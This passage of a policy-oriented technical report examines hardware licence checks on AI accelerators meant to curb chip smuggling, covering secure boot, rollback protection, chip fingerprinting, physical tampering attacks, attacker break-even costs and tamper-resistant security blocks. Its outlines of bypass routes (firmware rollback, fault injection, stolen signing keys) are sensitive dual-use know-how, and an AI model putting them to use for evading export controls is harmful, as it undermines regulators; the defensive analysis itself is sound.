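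The GPU then checks some of the same firmware again. An unidentified respondent who appears to know the hardware well explains the process in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The external device starts first and authenticates the firmware for the FSP, the security processor inside the GPU. The FSP's own boot ROM then authenticates that firmware again. The external device also controls the card's flash memory and any updates to it. An owner who wanted to load altered FSP firmware would therefore have to get past two checks, at least on cards that have the external device. Some cards may lack one, since the respondent lists it with the words "if present".

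According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), only firmware signed by Nvidia can run during start-up, and hardware blocks changes to it from loading until the next reset. This would make it hard to patch a licence check out of a running chip. But an attacker who found a flaw might still be able to change the data the firmware uses, such as the remaining allowance, without changing the firmware itself.

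According to the same white paper, confidential computing on these chips should resist software attacks, rollback to old software and the replay of old data. The paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is encouraging, because confidential computing is designed to guard against a hostile server operator, as a licence scheme would have to be. But it protects a customer's secrets from the operator, and it may not stop the two from working together against a regulator.

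Petrie inferred from the H100 brief that the chip has all the features he rates "high", because rollback protection needs secure memory to hold the minimum allowed firmware version. The inference is reasonable, but the brief describes protection for the firmware stored on the card. A licence check in the management firmware would be in a different file, which the owner's server sends to the chip at every start. If the rollback protection covers only the card's ROM, the owner could send an older management file with a valid signature and no licence check.

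Nvidia probably has some defence against the reinstallation of older firmware. It says it added firmware revocation over the Turing and Ampere generations, before Hopper. The public documents do not make clear whether revocation covers the management firmware on every H100, or whether it works the same way when confidential computing is off. For customers who use confidential computing on Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". That could mean the hardware blocks the older version, or only that Nvidia will not help a customer who installs it.

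It is also unknown how much space there is for licence records. The secure memory that Petrie infers could be in the external device instead of the GPU, and the two would then need a protected way to exchange messages about licences. There is some evidence that fuses on the GPU itself can be used after sale. Nvidia says that diagnostics on certain Hopper GPUs can burn fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels, so customers do not have to return the cards. Only Nvidia can say whether any spare fuses could hold licence numbers and whether ordinary firmware could burn them.

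Public information about Blackwell is similar. NVIDIA's *Security*, part of the manual for its DGX B200 server, describes encrypted firmware and a system that keeps unsigned files from being installed, but does not mention rollback protection. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Blackwell has stronger attestation and security controls than Hopper and Ampere.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Outsiders cannot answer these questions by inspecting the designs, because Nvidia does not publish them. Two open projects offer an alternative. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 as a design for a small security block that a manufacturer can build into a larger chip. The block has its own boot ROM and protected keys. It verifies its own firmware, takes fingerprints of the programs that the larger chip loads, and signs attestations.

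OpenTitan is a more complete security processor, with its own memory and cryptographic circuits. Google started the project with partners in 2019, and the non-profit company lowRISC manages it. A manufacturer can use OpenTitan as a separate chip on the board, roughly where the CEC sits on an H100 card, or include it in a larger chip. Caliptra would take over part of the FSP's work inside the GPU.

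The main benefit for a licence scheme is that a regulator, or a foreign customer who suspected a hidden kill switch, could read the design and the boot ROM's code, although they couldn't tell from the published files whether the factory had built exactly that design. Neither project is a licensing system, so a manufacturer would still have to add the licence test, the meter and the halting mechanism.

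Nvidia's documents on Hopper and Blackwell describe the CEC and the FSP as the basis of secure start-up and do not mention Caliptra or OpenTitan in that role. Nvidia supports Caliptra, but that does not show that its accelerators contain it. Caliptra has to be built into the silicon, so a firmware update could not add it to the H100s already in use.

### Identifying a chip by its manufacturing differences

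A stored key can identify a chip only while nobody has copied it. Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, and they tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. In their program, each of the GPU's blocks of arithmetic units waits briefly, then reads and increases a shared counter. The number a block reads shows when it reached the counter relative to the others. Tiny physical differences affect this order, so the pattern of results over many rounds differs from chip to chip.

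The length of each delay depends on a number called a seed, which the verifier sends. Like a nonce, the seed changes each time, so the race runs differently and a recorded answer is useless.

The researchers ran the program ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs as the stored reference and the other two as tests. The closest stored fingerprint came from the right GPU in 98.8% of tests. When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. At 98.5% accuracy, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators could have 150 wrong identifications in one round, and having more candidates would probably make mistakes more common. The researchers say that more GPUs would need more reference runs.

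*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) supports the basic idea with a different measurement. It compares how long each block of arithmetic units takes to reach the shared cache on two L40 cards. The averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the differences between corresponding blocks had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, with measurement noise of about 0.006 cycles. Part of the pattern probably comes from which blocks Nvidia disabled, since each L40 uses 142 of 144. Because the comparison covers two cards, it shows only that chips of one model can differ.

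Some fingerprints identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip, so they would not stop an owner from sharing a licence between two H100s. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses one such fingerprint, based on small rounding differences in arithmetic.

The H200 fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which is too slow for a location test. Light needs 17 ms to travel from Singapore to Guangzhou and back, or 0.6% of that time. A smuggler who made the program run 0.6% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, could hide that delay. The fingerprint would be more useful for checking a chip's identity separately, without a timer.

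Registration also takes a long time. The manufacturer has to measure each chip before selling it, so chips already sold have no factory reference. Each chip needs a separate reference for every seed the manufacturer plans to use, and a daily check for five years needs 1,826 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, this takes almost 12 hours per chip.

Fingerprints can also change. Temperature, voltage and ageing can alter the response of a circuit identified this way, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026). The H200 researchers list stability over a chip's life as untested. In a boot check, a chip whose fingerprint had drifted too far would not start, even for its lawful owner. The fingerprint program also needs the arithmetic units, so the firmware would have to release them for this job before it had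 authorised the chip. For now, fingerprints look more useful to an inspector who suspects a copied key than as part of the firmware's check.

### Updating chips already sold

A licence check could reach existing chips only through an update, if their hardware has the features it needs. Following Petrie's outline, the update would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer adds the check to its firmware, has outside researchers try to break it, and signs a release numbered above every earlier one.
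2. The owner installs the release and restarts the chip.
3. Once the new firmware has started successfully, it raises the version floor, so that the chip will refuse all earlier releases.
4. The regulator sends a nonce, and the chip returns an attestation that contains the nonce, its firmware version and its version floor.
5. The regulator compares the answer with the expected values, records the device ID as updated and issues the first licences.

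The licences would have to arrive before the restart, or honest owners' chips would be idle until step 5. The regulator could issue one short licence in advance and hold back the rest until it received the attestation.

Firmware updates can be awkward to install, even for owners who want them. On a DGX B200, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* tells customers to unplug all the power supplies to activate an update to the external security devices. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note, the update for the H100's external device failed on one Dell server because the server's own secure boot was on. Dell's fix was to turn secure boot off.

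Attestation can also fail on a chip whose security is intact. When diagnostics burn fuses to retire a faulty memory channel on a Hopper GPU, the chip's measurements change, and NVIDIA warns that attestation can then fail with some driver versions. This is currently a support problem, but if licences depended on attestation, the chip could stop working. The manufacturer would therefore have to keep the list of expected values up to date.

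Petrie suggests several ways to persuade owners to install the update. A government could require it by law, if it has the power, or offer easier approval for future chip purchases to owners who install it. The manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures work on companies that expect to keep buying chips openly, but a smuggler who already has 2,400 H100s in China has no warranty to lose and can keep using the old firmware indefinitely.

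The update therefore mainly protects chips that are still in lawful hands when it arrives. The Malaysian shell company put its chips in a local data centre to fool inspectors. If it had been forced to update them there, the check would still have been on the chips when they reached China.

### Faulty releases, boot ROM flaws and stolen keys

These protections all depend on a few programs and keys that thousands of chips share, so a single mistake in one of them can let users bypass the authorisation check on every chip that relies on it.

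A faulty signed release is the most likely of these mistakes. Nvidia made it when it published the driver that removed the RTX 3060's mining limit. Suppose the licence check arrives in release 10, release 12 has a flaw that lets owners bypass it, and release 13 fixes the flaw. A chip with its floor at 10 will accept release 12 as long as its owner avoids installing release 13, even if the chip has never run release 12. The regulator can refuse to issue more licences until an attestation shows a floor of 13, but this won't stop an owner who has bypassed the check, because they no longer need licences.

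The designer can limit this by keeping the licence test in a more trusted place than most of the firmware, such as the security module that CNAS proposed. Each licence could contain a minimum firmware version, and the module could raise the floor to that version before adding the allowance. If the flaw was in the management firmware and the module kept its own meter, the chip would still stop when the allowance ran out. A flaw in the module itself would defeat the scheme.

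A flaw in the boot ROM is worse because no update can remove it. In 2018, researchers published one in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. In USB recovery mode, the boot ROM failed to check the length of a request properly. An attacker with a cable could then overwrite memory and run their own program before the chip verified any signature. New consoles could have a corrected chip, but those already sold kept the flaw. The same attack would not work on an H100, which has different start-up code and no such USB port, but its owner would have just as much time to attack it undisturbed. The usual defence is to keep the boot ROM short and have outsiders review it before manufacture, which is one attraction of an open design.

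Anyone who steals the manufacturer's firmware signing key can make firmware without the check, and the chips will accept it as genuine. The thief would not need to forge any licences. In 2023, extortionists published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and researchers found that it included keys for signing start-up firmware. On some of the affected machines, the fingerprint of the matching public key was stored in fuses, which MSI could not change after sale.

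Firmware keys are easier to guard than licence keys in one respect, because a manufacturer signs a few releases a year, while a regulator might sign millions of licences. The manufacturer can keep the firmware key in a signing device that is never online and require several employees to approve each use. Petrie warns that an attacker might not have to steal the key, because an employee could slip a back door into a release that the company then signs as usual. The people who approve a signature should therefore also confirm that the file matches source code others have reviewed.

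If a key leaks, the manufacturer needs a way to make chips reject firmware signed with it. A typical design stores the fingerprints of several public keys and gives each key its own fuse. Burning that fuse retires the key, and the manufacturer signs later releases with the next one. NVIDIA lists key revocation among the functions of the H100's external device, but does not state how many keys the device can hold or who can retire one.

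An owner who benefits from a stolen firmware key will avoid the update that retires it, as with a stolen licence key. The manufacturer can limit the damage in advance by using a different firmware key for each chip model.

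## Protecting the check against physical tampering

The protections described so far assume that the chip behaves as designed, but an owner with physical access can try to change its behaviour. Petrie concedes that his firmware design is open to physical attack unless manufacturers also change the hardware. He argues, though, that such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

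Phones and bank cards face an easier version of this problem. A phone's security mostly protects the owner from a thief, and the owner can report the theft. A bank card must also resist tampering by its holder, but the bank can cancel the card or refuse a suspicious payment from its own computers. The owner of a smuggled accelerator is the adversary, and can keep the chip for years, ruin several others while practising, and perhaps get help from a government laboratory. Once the owner has removed the check, a regulator cannot block the chip's work from its own computers as a bank can block a payment.

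Existing products offer limited help. CNAS notes that chip firms do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Much tampering research concerns smart cards and small controllers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, whereas an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and runs at billions of cycles a second.

### Minimally, covertly and openly adversarial owners

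CNAS distinguishes three settings a chip may face, according to how much its owner will spend and whether they mind being caught. It calls anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism an adversary, including an ordinary company evading a rule.

| Setting | The owner | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very anxious not to be discovered | Secure boot, rollback protection, attestation and simple seals |
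| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily but still wants to avoid being caught | The same, plus seals that are hard to repair or copy, and inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and does not care who finds out | A chip that resists the attack or disables itself, with no inspector's help |

The middle column follows CNAS's definitions. The last column is partly inferred from CNAS's advice that tamper evidence can be enough where inspectors visit occasionally and that tamper-proofing should be a goal for later chips.

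A chip can pass through more than one setting. The shell company in Malaysia was covertly adversarial while it still had to deceive inspectors, but once the chips reached China, their new owner did not have to worry about inspections. Protections that a regulator chooses to suit the first buyer may therefore be too weak for the last.

### Classes of physical attack

Physical attacks on a boot check fall into four broad classes:

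- **Disturbing power or timing.** A brief disturbance, which may also come from a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, makes the chip miscalculate. If this happens during the licence test, the chip may accept a bad licence.
- **Reading or altering signals between components.** The owner intercepts messages that one part of the board sends to another, such as a reply that a licence is valid.
- **Replacing a component.** The owner swaps the part that holds the record or makes the decision. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, so reworking boards in quantity is already a business.
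- **Extracting a key.** The owner infers a key from side effects of a calculation, such as its power use, or reads it from the chip with the equipment that manufacturers use to diagnose faulty chips. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) covers both methods.

The tools for physically tampering with a chip are getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip. They add that smaller features and more layers of wiring make it harder to find the right place to tamper with on a modern chip.

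### Three published attacks

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked confidential computing on current server processors, extracting attestation keys from Intel's processors and other signing keys from software running in the protected mode of AMD's. They needed physical access, control of the server's operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the equipment cost for this kind of attack at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the TEE.fail attack as taking three minutes.

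The attack also affects other machines, because an extracted Intel key can sign false attestations for any processor. The researchers also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, but they did not report extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. In a boot check where each licence names a specific chip, a borrowed attestation would yield a licence only for the chip that produced it. Intel (2025) says its protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind.

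In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) used a laser to attack the RP2350A4, a small Raspberry Pi controller with its own secure boot. The equipment cost about $250,000, and he had to have the chip in hand and destructively prepare it to expose its back. After calibration, the attack took as little as five seconds. Plin tested only one unit, so he did not show that the attack works on others. An attacker would have to prepare each chip separately, but might not have to repeat the whole search for the laser-sensitive spot, since chips of one design share a layout. Finding such a spot among the H100's 80 billion transistors would probably be much harder.

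*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker may not need to open the machine. It describes using software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone who has the secret can compute the key for any firmware version, so a processor with old firmware could pass as up to date. A boot check that used a similar scheme could no longer rely on reports of the version floor. If every processor of that generation has the flaw, repeating the attack on thousands of them would cost very little.

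These results support Petrie's claim for attacks that alter each chip by hand, but count against it where one success yields something reusable. A laboratory attack can also lead to a cheap one, for example if it exposes hidden code in which the attacker then finds a software flaw. The drop from $170,000 to under $1,000 is also a reason not to rely on the price of equipment to deter attackers. A designer can limit the damage by giving every chip its own secrets, so that breaking one chip does not expose the others' secrets.

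### When an attack pays

Suppose an owner has N locked chips, which are worthless to him until he defeats the check. Developing the attack costs F once, and each attempt costs c. A share p of the chips work afterwards, and each working chip is worth V. His profit is:

N × (pV − c) − F

The attacker breaks even when N reaches F ÷ (pV − c). For V, the table uses Burga's H100 price of $25,000 instead of a resale price. The other figures are assumptions, except for the $250,000 of laser equipment included in the one-off cost of the laboratory attack.

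| Attack | One-off cost | Cost per attempt | Chips that work afterwards | Break-even | Result on 2,400 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and repeatable | $500,000 | $200 | 95% | 22 chips | $56 million profit |
| Laboratory bench | $2.25 million | $3,000 | 80% | 133 chips | $39 million profit |
| Delicate editing of each chip | $5 million | $30,000 | 50% | Never | $47 million loss |

Expensive equipment is a weak deterrent in this example because its cost is spread across 2,400 chips. The laboratory attack's one-off cost comes to about $940 a chip. The owner would give up only if each attempt cost more than about $19,000, or if the attack destroyed many more chips.

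A bench that handles one chip a day would take more than six years to process 2,400 chips. Ten benches would take eight months but cost another $2.25 million. The chips would also lose value while the attack was being developed. If development took two years, and a chip lost its value evenly over five, each would be worth $15,000 by then and the break-even would rise from 133 chips to 250.

Tampering is less profitable for a smuggler who has not yet bought the chips, because he has to recover the purchase price of every chip, including the ones he ruins. With the laboratory attack, he would have to sell each working chip for about $36,200, 45% more than he paid for it. A check that fails to stop someone who already has stolen chips might therefore still discourage a smuggler from buying chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets firmware measures the similarly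 modest aim of reducing the expected number of working smuggled chips.

A government may not care about resale value. Under the assumptions in the last row, it would pay about $64,000 per working chip on top of the purchase price. A rich state could afford that, and would be more likely to run short of laboratories and skilled staff than of money. Ansari considers editing thousands of chips one by one economically implausible even for states. He worries more that a state could compromise the supply chain by inserting a back door during design, manufacturing or packaging that would appear in every chip of a production run.

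### Moving the check onto the main die

If the licence test or its records sit on a separate component, as with the H100's external security device, the owner can try to intercept messages between that component and the accelerator chip, or replace one of them. Putting the test, the meter, the fuses and the keys on the same die, or piece of silicon, as the arithmetic units removes those exposed connections. It also prevents the owner from replacing the records or the arithmetic units separately.

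The H100 already has some of this protection. Its main memory is inside the same package as the processor, whereas the servers in the TEE.fail experiment used removable memory modules.

But accelerators increasingly consist of several dies in one package, so a designer must choose which one holds the check. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that a central security die can monitor only part of what the others do, and that a malicious die could bypass it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components compare identifiers and do not operate with a substitute. Manufacturers can build these changes only into new chips, and the changes do not stop attacks with lasers or fault-diagnosis equipment, which work on the die itself.

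### Redundant tests and sensors

A single yes-or-no test is vulnerable to physical disturbance because one wrong bit can turn a refusal into permission. To reduce this risk, the chip can repeat the test at unpredictable moments and start only if every result is "yes".

If a disturbance defeats a test one time in 100, an attacker who tries once a second succeeds after about 100 seconds on average. If three independent tests must all fail at once, the chance of success per attempt falls to one in a million and the average wait rises to 11.6 days. If the chip also allows only one attempt every ten seconds, the average wait becomes 116 days, and unlocking 2,400 chips on one bench would take about 760 years. The longer wait raises the attacker's cost per chip, which is what matters in the break-even example.

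However, the tests have to be independent through to the last step. The RP2350 keeps eight copies of the setting that disables its debugging access, and any three are enough to enforce it. Plin bypassed all eight by changing a single register that can override them while the chip is running. The chip's disturbance detectors did not stop him, even at their highest sensitivity. He concludes that redundancy should extend along the whole chain, from the stored setting to the register that grants access. In a boot check, that chain ends at the signal that holds the arithmetic units in reset. Three signature tests are of little use if a single unprotected bit can release the units. One response is to repeat the check in thousands of separate circuits.

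Sensors can detect abnormal voltage, clock speed, temperature or light. Setting their limits is hard on an accelerator because its power use can jump when a large job starts or stops. Narrow limits cause false alarms during ordinary work, while wide limits may miss small disturbances.

### Enclosures and wiping keys

A physical enclosure around the chip can be tamper-evident, meaning it shows that someone has opened it, or tamper-respondent, meaning it detects the opening and acts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that contains the accelerator, its memory and an extra processor that enforces the rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. This circuit is separate from the extra processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely and use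 it as a kill switch.

There are several ways to detect when someone opens the enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, proposes a mesh of fine conductors in the walls whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. It also suggests filling the enclosure with radio waves and monitoring their reflections for changes.

Both methods need electricity, so an attacker could wait until the chip is unplugged or in transit. A battery helps until it runs down. The memo also suggests supplying power during shipment, as with refrigerated goods, or making the loss of power trigger the disabling mechanism, though this would also destroy a chip left too long in a warehouse.

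O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure that does not need a battery. The chip derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer recover the key or anything encrypted with it. While the chip is running, the circuit that derives the key also monitors for tampering and wipes the key if it detects any.

The designer also has to decide what to wipe. Without its device key, a chip cannot prove its identity, so it would fail a location test or be refused a licence. Wiping this key is enough only if the check still works, because an attacker who opened the enclosure to remove the check would not need the key. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest wiping a key that the GPU needs to start, or settings that its external connections need to work.

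The August 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed this type of design as lacking a working prototype.

### What security certificates test

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store and use keys. It has four levels with increasingly strict physical requirements. Level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts, and Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals. At Level 3, a module with a removable cover must wipe its unprotected secrets when someone opens it, and the laboratory also considers abnormal voltages and temperatures. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and to protect itself against disturbances that cause errors.

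Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, the manufacturer instead states what its product protects and against whom, and a laboratory examines those claims. Evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thorough the examination was, so a higher number does not by itself mean a stronger product. A separate rating describes how capable an attacker the product resisted, based on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. For smart cards, laboratories score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Separate scores would also be useful for accelerators, because they match the one-off cost and the cost per attempt in the break-even example.

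Neither certificate would show whether a boot check is secure, because a laboratory could certify the module that verifies licences without examining the signal that stops the arithmetic units. O'Gara and colleagues propose standards modelled on FIPS 140 Levels 3 and 4, with additions for high-performance chips and for keys that leak through side effects such as power use.

### Cooling, repair and false alarms

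A bank card's chip can be sealed in solid plastic, but an AI accelerator's enclosure has to let out heat and carry fast links to other accelerators. The server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies both requirements as obstacles, because an attacker could exploit any path through the enclosure wall. If poorer cooling slowed 10,000 accelerators by 2%, the owner would lose the equivalent of 200 chips, or $5 million at $25,000 each.

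Repair costs depend on how much the enclosure holds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers enclosing one chip, one circuit board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. Larger enclosures require fewer walls and keep more of the links inside, but technicians cannot open them to replace one part. Suppose 5% of 10,000 chips fail each year, and each failure means sending away a sealed tray of eight chips for two weeks. The seven working chips on each tray would also sit idle, wasting about $670,000 of hardware time a year.

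The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on the response. If each chip has one false alarm every 1,000 years, a data centre with 10,000 chips has ten a year. Destroying the chip each time would cost $250,000 a year. Wiping its keys and sending it to the manufacturer for two weeks would cost about $2,000 a year in lost hardware time, plus shipping and labour. With either response, a false alarm during a large training run could also waste about $2,900 of unsaved work, as in the earlier example.

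At these rates, the expense looks bearable compared with $250 million of accelerators. It would be more dangerous if a shared cause, such as a cooling failure, made every enclosure in a building react at once. A chip that can recover with the manufacturer's help therefore seems better for honest owners than one that destroys itself. This option helps smugglers little, because they cannot send their chips to the manufacturer.

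### Inspection

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks for it. An inspector can compare the device IDs in a rack with the regulator's list, examine the seals and ask each chip for a fresh attestation. Petrie suggests random inspections, which do not have to cover every chip. If an owner has tampered with 100 of 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to about 26%.

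These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every altered chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, so skilled attackers need to test the seals too.

Ansari compares the approach to the International Atomic Energy Agency's, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material. He argues that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave traces if a state attacks its own chips. This suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors and would suffer if caught cheating, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips in a country that refuses to let inspectors in.

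Hendrycks and colleagues propose more visits by enforcement officers, supported by tamper-evident cameras that show whether declared chips are still in place. They also propose that officials verify the disposal of chips that owners report as broken or obsolete. Otherwise, an owner could report 100 working accelerators as scrapped and sell them to a smuggler, and the inspector's list would still match the racks.

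## Building the check into the computing circuits

In a firmware check, a single decision by one program controls the whole chip. An attacker who can make the check pass, using a laser, a software flaw or a leaked key, unlocks every arithmetic unit at once. Repeating the test doesn't help if all the tests end in the same signal, which was the weakness in the Raspberry Pi controller that Plin attacked.

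In his September 2025 paper, Petrie proposes placing thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, among the chip's arithmetic units. Each would verify its own licences, keep its own allowance and control a small part of the chip's ordinary work. He wants to stop anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He mainly considers a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a government that attacks openly as the harder case.

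### Inside one security block

A block has an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. To request a licence, it needs an unpredictable nonce (a number used only once). Petrie's block makes one with a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that each turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number of gates is odd, the loop never settles and its signal keeps flipping. Heat in the circuit makes the timing slightly irregular, so sampling the signal gives random bits. Petrie cites a design that needs only 70 transistors.

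An attacker might try to make the bits predictable, for example by interfering with the power supply. To guard against this, the block can combine several sources with XOR, an operation that gives 1 when its two input bits differ. If one source is stuck at 1 but another is still random, the result is still random.

A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces, sends them out and passes each returning licence to the right block. Petrie suggests using processor cores that Nvidia's chips already contain. The controller needs less protection than the blocks because each block checks its licences itself. Someone who took over the controller could stop licences from reaching the blocks but could not forge them.

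The block verifies a licence with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, or ECDSA, which does the same job as RSA with shorter keys. It uses points on a curve. Adding two points gives another point on the curve, and adding a point G to itself d times gives d·G. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from d·G to d on existing computers when d is large. The regulator keeps d secret and publishes Q = d·G. To sign a fingerprint h, it picks a fresh secret number k and computes two values, using remainders as in RSA:

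r = the x-coordinate of k·G

s = (h + r·d) ÷ k

The block has G and Q, but not d or k. It computes

(h ÷ s)·G + (r ÷ s)·Q

and accepts the licence if the x-coordinate of the result is r. Since Q is d·G, the sum equals ((h + r·d) ÷ s)·G, which is k·G. The fingerprint covers the nonce, so a licence made for another block fails the test.

The factory builds Q into the block's wiring, where nobody can overwrite it. The block contains no secret, so an attacker who photographs the circuit or measures its power use learns nothing that would help forge a licence.

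A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, and the block subtracts one for each operation it performs. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles for the whole chip, but here each block counts only its own work, so the busiest blocks run out first. To make a licence last at least a day, the regulator would have to set the allowance high enough for a block that works on every cycle.

A block can control a very simple operation. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. Other blocks could perform additions. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch stops, and any calculation that depends on it fails. The designer can put the switch's transistors beside the security circuit, so an attacker who tries to edit one risks damaging the other. The extra circuitry adds a small delay, so designers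 would place the blocks where the chip's timing has some slack.

### Area, power and licence traffic

The signature circuit takes up nearly all of a block. Petrie cites a compact one with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

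The paper gives no figure for power. If the blocks used power in proportion to their transistor count, 10,000 of them would draw about 3.5 of the H100's 700 watts. The true figure is probably lower, because the signature circuits would be idle except when licences arrived.

Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. A network can easily carry this, but the regulator would have much more signing to do. If a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block's licence were renewed twice a day, the regulator would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second, compared with fewer than two for the weekly stored licences described earlier. It could instead sign one fingerprint covering all of a chip's nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry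 to confirm that its own nonce was included.

Petrie warns that owners may also worry about data leaking out, especially from data centres that they keep off the internet. Encrypted data looks like a random nonce, so an owner could not tell whether a hidden back door was using the requests to send out secrets. If each chip sent 16 kilobytes twice a day, 10,000 chips would send 320 megabytes a day. Leaking a 140-gigabyte model at that rate would take more than a year, but leaking passwords would take very little time.

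### Why an attacker has to defeat many blocks

Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past every block (or a majority of them, as he says elsewhere in the paper) without damaging the chip. How many blocks the attacker has to defeat depends on what they control. If each one controls a separate arithmetic unit, defeating half of them gives the attacker the use of about half the chip. If they sit on paths that every calculation uses, a single working block can stop all calculation.

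Suppose an attacker has to edit every block by hand. This table gives the chance of getting through a whole chip without a mistake:

| Success rate per block | 1 block | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

Even an attacker who made no mistakes would need about a week to get through 1,000 blocks on one chip at ten minutes a block, so unlocking 2,400 chips with one machine would take about 46 years. Petrie adds that the smallest features on AI accelerators are too fine for most ion-beam editing tools.

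Disturbing the power supply is a more worrying attack, because it can affect every block at once. The attacker can also unlock the blocks a few at a time, since a block that wrongly accepts a licence keeps its allowance while the attacker works on the others. If each disturbance unlocked 1% of the remaining blocks, all 1,000 would be unlocked after roughly 750 attempts, or about 12 minutes at one a second.

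Petrie proposes two defences. The blocks could run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance cannot catch them all at the critical moment. Each block could also have a detector that resets its allowance to zero when it senses a disturbance. In the example above, if each detector caught half the disturbances, only about 2% of the blocks would be open at any time. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well the detectors work. The Raspberry Pi controller's detectors failed to stop a laser attack, although attacking these blocks one at a time with a laser would be much slower.

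An attacker could also write programs that use only parts of the chip no block controls. To prevent this, Petrie wants auditors to examine the layout and confirm that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

### A flaw shared by every block

The table assumes that defeating one block does not make the next one easier to defeat. That assumption would be wrong if all the blocks shared a flawed design. Suppose a malformed licence makes a block's allowance jump to its maximum. Anyone who discovered this could send a similar file to every block and unlock the chip in seconds, using only software. If there is a 1% chance that the design contains such a flaw, the chance of a break-in is at least 1%, whether the chip has ten blocks or 10,000.

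Petrie suggests keeping the blocks small, proving mathematically that their logic is correct, and putting several independently designed types on each chip. If each of three types had a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three had one would be 0.0008%. This assumes the flaws are independent, which is optimistic because engineers working from the same specification can make the same mistake. Each type also has to control something essential, or an attacker could leave its blocks closed.

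Using several types of block carries a risk for honest owners, because a flaw can also make a block reject good licences, and one faulty type would be enough to stop the chip. If three types each had a 2% chance of such a flaw, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one was faulty. Petrie replies that designers already manage this kind of risk for the other circuits in a chip. But manufacturers can sometimes use firmware to work around a faulty circuit, and these blocks are meant to prevent that.

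The built-in public key has the same drawback. If someone stole the matching signing key, the manufacturer could not replace the public key in these chips, although it could with a firmware check.

### Blocks that avoid a particular weakness

Petrie also sketches three other kinds of block, each of which avoids relying on something that might fail.

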